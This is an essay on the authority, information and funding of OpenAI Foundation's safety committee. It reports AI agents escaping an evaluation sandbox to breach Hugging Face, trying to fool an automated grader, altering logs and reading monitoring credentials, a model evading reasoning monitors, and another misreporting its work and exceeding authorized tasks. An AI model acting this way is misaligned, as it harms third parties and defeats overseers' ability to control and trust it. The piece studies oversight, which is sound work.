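Whether the company has to wait for the committee's approval before a launch matters a lot for part-time directors. If it does, members who are unsure can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. Otherwise, they have to find a reason to intervene before the launch date, and doing nothing amounts to approval. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company may specify which rule applies.

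The Committee's role in writing the rules is also unclear. In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety and security framework that the Committee would approve. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and management decides on them, with no separate step for the Committee. OpenAI may have meant a different document in 2024, and the Committee may have approved the 2025 text. But the written procedure lets managers change the rules that bind them unless the Committee objects.

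### Training and internal use

Some of the worst accidents could happen before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation.

Management's own rules cover part of this stage. The Preparedness Framework applies to agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability. A model with High cyber capability needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added an alignment test that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and similar models must pass before internal use.

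The Committee's power to stop training is less certain than its power to halt a release. It reviews the development of models as well as their deployment, so it can examine how the company trains them. But halting a release is the strongest measure listed in paragraph 11. To stop a training run, the Committee would probably have to rely on its approval right over actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase that OpenAI has never publicly explained.

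It is reasonable to read the Committee's authority as either including or excluding the power to stop research. Starting to train a model that may be able to attack well-protected computer systems is a safety decision in the ordinary sense. The company could reply that the state agreements would not single out releases if the Committee could already stop research. Even on this narrower reading, the Committee could require safeguards during training, such as better monitoring or isolation from the internet, and the company would have to delay the run if it could not provide them in time.

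| Stage | Who decides first | What the Committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Management | Review it, probably require safeguards, and perhaps stop it |
| Use inside OpenAI | Management | The same |
| Rating a model's capabilities | Safety Advisory Group | Demand reports |
| Release | Chief executive or a designate | Require safeguards, or delay or halt the release |
| After release | Management | Receive monitoring reports and probably require safeguards |

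Christiano's reasons for joining the Committee show why the first two rows matter. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano warned AI systems could soon automate AI research, which would sharply speed up progress, and that training could give them incentives to undermine human control and hide their actions. This would begin inside a company, possibly months before it offered the model to anyone. If the Committee can halt only releases, it would act too late to prevent the danger that most worries Christiano, its newest member.

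### Gaps in the framework

OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, six months before the recapitalization, although it had said it would review the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain notes that 17 months later the text still did not reflect that there were two OpenAI entities, or that the state agreements let the Committee require safeguards. The old wording cannot override those agreements, but an employee who followed it would find no point at which the company needs the Committee's consent.

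The framework has a more serious gap for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. It had not updated the framework when it rated Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026, so the Committee had no written standard for checking the safeguards on the most dangerous model OpenAI had built.

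Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The Committee could refuse the change, but the clause gives it no specific role. To refuse, its members would have to resist the argument that restraint achieves little when rivals go ahead.

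In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to Not For Private Gain, this version omits the promise to stop developing Critical models and mostly applies to models the company deploys externally. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published frameworks. If the law applies only to the second document, these fines do not cover promises that appear only in the first, and the Committee is the body best placed to hold the company to them.

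OpenAI may have had good reasons for writing two documents. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules will write them narrowly, and it may still intend to keep its broader voluntary promises. But those promises depend on the company's good faith and on how closely the Committee checks that it keeps them.

### The delays that Kolter described

Kolter testified on May 12, 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript. He added that the Committee had asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, and that this had also delayed models. Not For Private Gain, which doubts much of the Foundation's oversight, counts OpenAI as compliant with the promise about halting releases because of this testimony.

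The requests for data may be better evidence of real control than the two formal requests. Members who approved everything on trust, like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, would have little reason to ask for more tests. The company also seems to have held the models back until it answered, though it could have tried to release them first and send the data later. This suggests the Committee has some influence even when it does not formally object.

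The testimony leaves out the dates, the models, the length of the delays and the reasons for them. A delay could mean three days to finish a test report or three months to rebuild a safeguard. The reasons matter even more than the length. If the Committee only noticed missing paperwork, executives probably agreed at once. The delays show real authority, in the sense economists use, only if the Committee looked at the same evidence as the executives, reached a different conclusion and so changed a decision that management would otherwise have taken.

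Kolter said the Committee "requested" a delay, although it has the power to require one. This may have been politeness, or the company may have agreed before the Committee needed to give an order. Because the company did not push back, the Committee did not need to go further. The testimony therefore does not show what would happen if the chief executive openly disagreed with the Committee.

The dates of the two requests would help to test the view that dual directors always side with the company. The Committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, more than a year before the recapitalization created a second board. At the time of the testimony, it had one member who served only the Foundation, Kolter, and probably three dual directors, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all four voted, a majority needed three votes, so at least two dual directors must have supported any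 formal request made after October 2025. Such a request would be the best evidence so far against that view. If both requests came earlier, they show only that the dual directors were willing to delay a model before they had seats on the company's board.

The testimony also does not show whether the Committee was strict enough. In February 2026, critics claimed that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law, and OpenAI disputed the claim. The Committee may have examined that release closely and found nothing wrong, or it may have paid little attention to it. A list of the releases the Committee reviewed, with the questions it asked about each, would be more useful for judging its work than a count of delays.

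### The release of GPT-6 Astra

If the Committee's members considered Astra's release, it was their hardest known decision, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as Critical. OpenAI first said on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Later that month it said that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs would remain paused until they met stricter security rules. It resumed its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Officials declined that day to give a release date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

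The company followed the purpose of its framework more closely than its wording. It paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it assessed Astra. Its defenders can say that the rule on halting development applies only once a model is Critical, and that the safeguards were in place by the time of the formal rating. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will become Critical. Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised these safeguards as needed instead of taking them from an existing standard.

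A careful overseer could have argued for release or for further delay. In tests that tried to trick the models into prohibited cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

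The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's researchers check a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to misbehave. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that Astra was better behaved overall, that the company regards good behaviour as the main protection, and that it had added monitoring whenever the released model uses tools. OpenAI's argument for release is reasonable, but it relies partly on tests of a model that can sometimes hide its reasoning. An independent committee would be useful for questioning that kind of argument.

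In the public record, the decision is attributed to management. Neither of OpenAI's two September announcements mentions the Committee, and the officials who explained Astra's safeguards to reporters included Amelia Glaese, a vice-president, and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated had the authority to make the final decision.

The Committee probably still reviewed the model. OpenAI had promised in 2024 to brief the Committee on major releases, and skipping the first Critical model would be strange. Most likely, management decided to release Astra and the Committee let the decision stand, perhaps after asking for changes or more data. Nearly four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, which would have left time for this. Christiano did not announce that he was joining until September 9, so he had no vote on the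 release.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on September 28 it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the company's own testing had shown the model to be more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

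These were behavioural faults, while the framework's thresholds measure capability. They illustrate why the state agreements let the Committee halt a model that the thresholds would allow. But Jain explained the decision as a judgment about the company's own standards, and nothing in that explanation suggests that the Committee ordered it.

If the Committee had a part in the hold, OpenAI had some reason to say so. Two attorneys general had insisted on the Committee's powers, and a publicly announced halt by the Committee would have been the best proof that those powers worked. OpenAI did not credit the Committee, which is weak evidence that management acted on its own. The evidence is weak because companies rarely discuss their directors' deliberations, and executives may want investors to think that management makes the difficult decisions. The hold came about three weeks after Christiano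 announced that he was joining the Committee, but the test results are enough to explain it.

It matters who decided because the mission-only rule binds the Committee's members and the company's directors, including Altman, but does not clearly bind the staff who set the standard and recommend whether a model meets it. Jain told reporters that there is "a trade-off" for anything involving safety and alignment, without specifying what the company trades against safety. It could be the model's usefulness, which also bears on the mission, or revenue.

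Managers may still have held the model back because they expected the Committee to insist on it. But the company's own pauses in July, August and September are much better documented than the Committee's two formal requests, so most of what outsiders know about restraint at OpenAI is about its managers.

### Who sits on the Committee now

Christiano wrote that he was joining the board to serve on the Committee. The four members OpenAI named in 2024 are all still Foundation directors, and none is publicly known to have left the Committee. If all four remain, it has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three also sit on the company's board, so most members of the body that can stop the company's products would have a duty to its shareholders. Of the three, only D'Angelo has an alleged commercial tie to OpenAI.

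Christiano's vote counts for much more on the Committee than on the full board. When the Committee had four members, Kolter needed two of the three dual directors for a majority. He and Christiano now need only one. If both were certain to favour a delay and each dual director independently had a 30 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of a majority would have risen from about 22 percent to about 66 percent. If each dual director's chance were 10 percent, it would have risen from about 3 percent to 27 percent. The same assumptions gave much smaller gains on the full board.

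Attendance could matter too, because Delaware's default rules on attendance and voting are the same for a committee as for a full board. If only Kolter, Christiano and one of the other three members attended, Kolter and Christiano could halt a release by themselves, unless the unpublished resolution on the Committee's authority sets a stricter rule.

The Foundation's board could also weaken the Committee without changing its legal powers. The state agreements require the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board, but do not seem to require this of the other members. A board with nine dual directors could appoint two more of them to the Committee. Kolter and Christiano would then need the votes of two of the five dual directors for a majority, instead of one of three.

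If just one of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman left the company's board but stayed on the Committee, three of its five members would serve only the Foundation. On the stricter reading of OpenAI's promise to California about a "current" director, OpenAI should already have moved one existing director off the company's board. That move and Christiano's appointment could together have given the Committee a majority of members with no duty to the company's shareholders.

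## What do the Foundation's overseers get told, and can they check it?

A majority on the Committee is useful only if its members know there is something to vote on. They serve part-time, and most of what they know about the company's models comes from the managers they oversee. A manager can leave a problem out of a briefing, but probably more often the manager has not heard about it either. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E is the chance that a board learns enough to judge for itself, and the Foundation's information rights are an attempt to raise it.

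### Rights to information

As the Committee's chair, Kolter gets the company board's papers, and paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's memorandum also entitles him to any other information the board receives about AI safety and security. If managers don't tell the directors about an incident, the clause doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. The clause covers only the chair, so Christiano's observer seat seems to depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

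The Committee's powers to review safety practices and demand reports go further. Delaware law also lets any director inspect a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company, so they cannot use this right there, but D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman can. This gives the Committee members whom critics trust least the strongest legal claim to see the company's files. To use any of these rights well, a member has to know what to ask for.

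The Support and Services Agreement, an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company, could help with that. It is the contract behind paragraph 13, which entitles the Foundation to free staff and resources and gives its board the final decision on what it reasonably needs. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The Foundation could, for example, ask for two security engineers for three months to review the company's incident files and report to the Committee on anything managers had left out.

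The agreement would be harder to use for this than it looks. The engineers would later return to work for the managers they had been checking. The memorandum's open-ended list of resources does not mention internal records such as incident logs, although a log could count as a resource. The company may also insist on arrangements to protect the value of its research and intellectual property. If the company refused a request, the Foundation's full board would decide, and Kolter and Christiano would need four dual directors to agree with them.

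### What former directors say they did not hear before November 2023

The old board had more power than the present one and still complained of being uninformed. Toner's best-known example is that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

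Within days, Altman said at a United Nations conference on AI that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that its underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that the board had discussed plans for releasing more capable models. OpenAI said it had used Altman's name for the fund temporarily, to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the WilmerHale review.

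These answers partly explain why nobody told the board. Staff who thought they were releasing a small demonstration had little reason to call the directors. But this also shows the weakness of relying on managers to decide what is important, since they did not foresee which release would matter most. The answer about the fund explains why OpenAI set it up that way, but not why the directors did not know.

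Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two incidents that show when a director can check what managers report. In late 2022 Altman told the board that the safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The independent directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

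Toner could check the claim about the features because there was a document to compare it with. Nobody had made any claim about India, so the directors had nothing to check. The rights in the memorandum would help a director in Toner's position much more than they would help directors who had not heard of the test.

### Who noticed what before the Hugging Face breach

In 2026 OpenAI's agents caused the company's most serious known security incident. Staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August. The tests involved measure how well models can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI runs them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

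| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 5 | Incident responders | Found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
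| July 7 | OpenAI | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Disclosed the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | Received an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
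| July 20 | OpenAI | Linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Disclosed its role publicly |

The July 17 entry is the most revealing. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it had been harmed, four days after the end of an attack for which OpenAI was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took about a week to discover its part in the breach. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise the July 19 alert, as the company stressed, but staff made the connection only after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and compared notes with Hugging Face.

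Information about the agents stopped well below board level. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it or understand why agents communicating with each other mattered. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests, and by the next day agents had found a new way onto the internet.

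Congressman Greg Casar objected in a letter to OpenAI that evaluations had continued after each alert. They did continue after the June 27 alert. After the July 5 alert, staff shut down the affected service but resumed evaluations two days later, which was too soon. Casar also wrote that important questions from his August 10 letter remained unanswered. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

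The executives may not have understood the warnings themselves, so this record is not evidence that they hid them from the Committee. That is a more awkward problem for the Foundation than concealment would be. Kolter could have attended every board meeting in June and read every document, and still learned nothing about the message board.

Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If a Committee member had asked in June which tests of powerful models ran without that monitoring, someone at OpenAI could have answered accurately, even if nobody had spotted the agents.

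A made-up example shows why an independent source of information would help. Suppose a warning reaches the Committee only if the team that sees it reports it, the incident's leaders grasp its importance, and executives pass it on. If each step works 70 percent of the time, the Committee hears about 34 percent of warnings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Improving one step to 90 percent raises this to 44 percent. Instead adding a separate channel that catches only 30 percent of warnings, such as an engineer who works for the Committee, raises it from 34 to 54 percent, if that channel's failures are independent of failures in the other steps.

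### When the Committee learned of it

The earliest public sign that the Committee knew is a July 21 statement in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the Committee on strict new infrastructure controls and their impact. OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers only the day before, so either the company meant to brief the Committee regularly from then on, or the briefings had started earlier, perhaps after the July 5 incident.

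Nothing public shows whether the Committee was told about the warnings of late May, June 27 or July 5 when they happened. In September, Not For Private Gain could not determine this and asked OpenAI to disclose it. On September 9, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman to ask when the Committee was informed, what part it had played in overseeing the investigation, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. He asked for answers by September 24 (Blumenthal, 2026).

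Whether the Committee was told matters most for July 5 to 7. A security team receives many alerts like the one on June 27, and no sensible company would send them all to its directors. By July 5, though, responders had found an administrator-level compromise of an internal system, and they knew from June 27 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had been active there. Restarting the same kind of test two days later was a safety and security decision in the ordinary sense, and the Committee has a right to approve such decisions. If nobody told its members, they could not use that right on the one occasion when it might have prevented the breach.

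OpenAI has since begun writing an escalation procedure for misbehaving models. It will set the severity levels that trigger a response, name the teams that must take part, and specify who can pause a test or approve its restart. As OpenAI describes the procedure, no severity level requires staff to notify the Committee. The technical report mentions the Committee separately, as the body that provides independent board-level oversight. A duty to notify the Committee would be simple to add, and directors would no longer have to guess what to ask.

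### Who works for the overseers

The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. It announced a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold, and said it was looking for an executive director. Its other early hires run its grants. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the programme on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen leads the one on life sciences.

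By September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anybody at the Foundation worked on overseeing the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and it appears not to have appointed one since. The hires match Taylor's description of the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization", so the remark is harder to dismiss as careless.

The Committee has no known staff, but the company may have lent it people under the Support and Services Agreement, and neither side would have had to announce that. Kolter and Christiano also know the subject better than most people they could hire. Their expertise helps them understand a report quickly, but finding out what it omits takes weeks, and Kolter is also a professor while Christiano still has a government post.

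The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of the work involved, since the outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. One person spending a minute on each message would need about 29 weeks of full-time work. In practice investigators use software and samples, but somebody has to choose the samples and judge the results. A committee without staff has to accept the choices of whoever prepared its briefing.

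Cost is not a plausible obstacle to having oversight staff. Ten specialists paid $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, at most 1 percent of the $1 billion or more that the Foundation said in March it planned to spend within a year. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13 because the Foundation looks under-resourced. That rating may blame the wrong party, because the company has to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires. If the Foundation's directors have never asked for oversight staff, the failure is theirs and the company has broken no promise.

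Critics see a further loss inside the company. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology news site The Next Web that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now answer for separate risks.

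Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, so the Committee no longer has one person whose whole job is to know how dangerous the models are. Jain can still give it an overall picture, but also has to answer for the safety work as a whole. The Next Web also gives the case for the change, which is that people who sit beside the engineers may see problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and forgotten.

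If the Committee approves the company's actions on safety and security, those would seem to include reorganizing the people who assess catastrophic risk. Neither OpenAI's denial nor The Next Web's account mentions the Committee. Its members may have discussed the change or regarded it as a staffing matter for management.

### Outside investigators and published reports

The best evidence that overseers can get reliable information comes from the weeks after the disclosure. OpenAI said on July 24 that its review was proceeding with the Committee's oversight (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings and asked two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages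 of their own.

On July 21 OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Outside reviewers at METR and Redwood later read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August account also describes agents that already had the answers and kept going. Committee members who relied on the July explanation would have misunderstood what their company's models were trying to do.

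METR praised OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff and called the access an excellent precedent. OpenAI also published facts that embarrassed it, including the June 27 advice to let the evaluation continue. A company determined to hide information from its overseers would be unlikely to do this.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only July 7 to 13, the week of the attack. That was a reasonable period for studying the agents, but it left out late May, June 27 and July 5, when staff saw warnings and decided what to do about them. The most important question for the Foundation is who knew what and whether they passed it on, and the public and probably the Committee have only OpenAI's word on that. Blumenthal cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit.

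It would also matter who the investigators worked for. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the company's outside lawyers, and OpenAI approached METR and Redwood itself. After the 2023 crisis, the board hired WilmerHale, so the lawyers answered to the directors. The Committee could have chosen its own investigators in July and had them examine the period from May to July. Instead, OpenAI's updates describe the Committee as receiving briefings, and on July 28 the company promised to go over the completed review with the Committee.

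Outside researchers soon also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal's letter, the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew of this by June and took steps to cut off access. If they are right, staff had another warning before the breach, and the overseers should have heard about it. OpenAI's July 28 statement that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face could still be true, since posting on a neglected website is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers.

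Even an investigator with full access depends on the company's records. METR and Redwood found agents working to alter logs of their own actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. These findings do not show that agents falsified the evidence investigators later used. But a committee checking its briefings now has to ask whether the underlying logs are reliable, as well as whether managers have been candid.

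On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, METR published a review that reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, based on several weeks of testing with deep access. Regular reviews like this would give the Committee a source of information outside the chain of command, provided the evaluators can take their findings directly to its members.

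Employees are the other such source, as the directors found in 2022 when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that how OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In the letter, the three respond to allegations about a press leak, dealings with outsiders and access to an executive's email, and they deny wrongdoing. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing them.

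The letter also contains evidence that staff could talk to the board. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and describes discussing this with board members as well as executives. If staff now avoid such conversations, the Committee will lose information that nothing in the state agreements replaces. Its members could recover that information without new powers, because they can already review the company's safety practices and nothing in the memorandum prevents them from interviewing employees without a manager present.

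## How does the Foundation's wealth affect its willingness to restrain the company?

Even if the Committee hears about a danger in time, it must be willing to act on it, which could be expensive. Nearly everything the Foundation owns is a claim on the company it oversees, so its wealth would shrink if halting a release frightened investors. But the same wealth could make the directors bolder, because a charity with plenty of its own money doesn't need to please the company. That effect depends on whether the Foundation can turn its shares into cash without the company's help.

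### What the Foundation owns

When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant, which entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold.

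The company's value has more than doubled since then. Investors put in another $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion.

The Foundation's stake may now be larger than the estimated 22.3 percent. An unconfirmed ownership table that leaked around the time of the March round lists it at 25.8 percent, according to Celebrity Net Worth's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Spreadsheet Reveals Ashton Kutcher Invested $30 Million*. In October the company still described the stake as about a quarter, as La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reported. At the November valuation, the shares are worth about $279 billion if the stake is 22.3 percent and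 $323 billion if it is 25.8 percent. These values are based on the price investors paid for small slices of the company, so the Foundation could not sell its whole stake at that price.

### How shares become money

Until recently the nonprofit had very little cash. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and granted $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for that year appears to show that its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14 million. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, so it must have received new money. That money was most likely a gift from the company, because OpenAI had announced a $50 million fund for community nonprofits in September 2025, before the recapitalization.

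Gifts from the company are the weakest source of funding for a charity that is supposed to oversee it. The company's managers and directors decide whether to give, so each year the Foundation would have to ask the people it may need to overrule for its budget. The Foundation could in principle replace company directors who refused, but all nine also sit on its own board, so a refusal would mean that most of that board had agreed to it. The company's duty to supply free staff and other support does not clearly extend to cash for grants.

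The company's board also decides whether to pay a dividend. Every ordinary share would receive the same amount, and the Foundation holds 22.3 percent, so the company would have to pay out about $4.5 billion for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. It has no profits to pay this from. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. No dividend has been publicly reported, and paying one now would in effect hand new investors' money to old ones.

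Of the ways the Foundation could raise money, selling shares depends least on the company. The Foundation's board decides whether to sell, but the company's consent may still be necessary because private companies usually restrict who may buy their shares. Employees have sold shares several times. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and about $7 billion in a sale that finished in August 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO*. Nobody has publicly reported a sale by the Foundation. It could have raised $1 billion at the November price by selling less than 0.5% of its shares.

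Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March 2026, announced the Foundation's pledge to spend at least $1 billion within a year. It credits the recapitalization with giving the Foundation access to significant resources but does not explain where the cash would come from. The source of the cash matters a good deal for control. If the Foundation sold shares, it has already shown that it can fund itself, but if the company gave it the money, the largest nonprofit in the United States still depends on the company for funding.

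### How little it has spent

The 2025 grants came to about 2.5 cents for every $100 the Foundation owned at the end of that year. Nearly all of them came from one programme, which gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The $1 billion pledge is still only 60 cents per $100.

The Foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. It approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. One of the larger commitments was $250 million to study the economic effects of AI. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and resilience to AI, without a timetable.

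Most large American foundations have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion on the Foundation's $167 billion. The Foundation doesn't have to, because despite its name it is legally a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalization. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called its first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

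The Foundation had almost no staff in 2025 and could easily have wasted $8 billion, so its slow start isn't necessarily a fault. But the slow start means it has never needed much cash and has had little reason to sell shares.

Grants can also weaken outside pressure on the Foundation to do its job, because charities hesitate to criticize a funder. The early evidence is mildly reassuring. PICO California, a community organizing network in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, received $450,000. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant carried no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual legal ones, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. Recipients in the Foundation's $50 million 2026 round were also free to use any company's AI tools or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

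Grants for AI safety are a harder test of the Foundation's independence. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation will avoid funding work that could expose faults in OpenAI's own models. Taylor's note lists independent model testing among the work the Foundation will support. If the Foundation paid for tests that embarrassed the company shortly before a share offering, that would be good evidence that its wealth had not made it reluctant to restrain the company.

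### What a halt would cost

When OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, the Foundation's 22.3 percent stake was worth about $190 billion. A safety halt that cut the company's value by 10 percent would have cost the Foundation about $19 billion, or nineteen times what it had pledged to spend in a year. The table repeats this calculation for other dates. The 2023 row uses a stake of about 2 percent, which Not For Private Gain takes from press reports, and leaves out the nonprofit's right at that time to profits above the investors' caps.

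| Date | Company's value | Foundation's stake | Value of its shares | Loss if the company's value fell 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $86 billion | 2 percent | $1.7 billion | $0.2 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26 percent | $130 billion | $13 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3 percent | $190 billion | $19 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 22.3 percent | $279 billion | $28 billion |
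| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 25.8 percent | $323 billion | $32 billion |

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 risked much less of the charity's money than a board that did the same today would. They also risked a large but very uncertain claim on future profits, which nobody could have sold.

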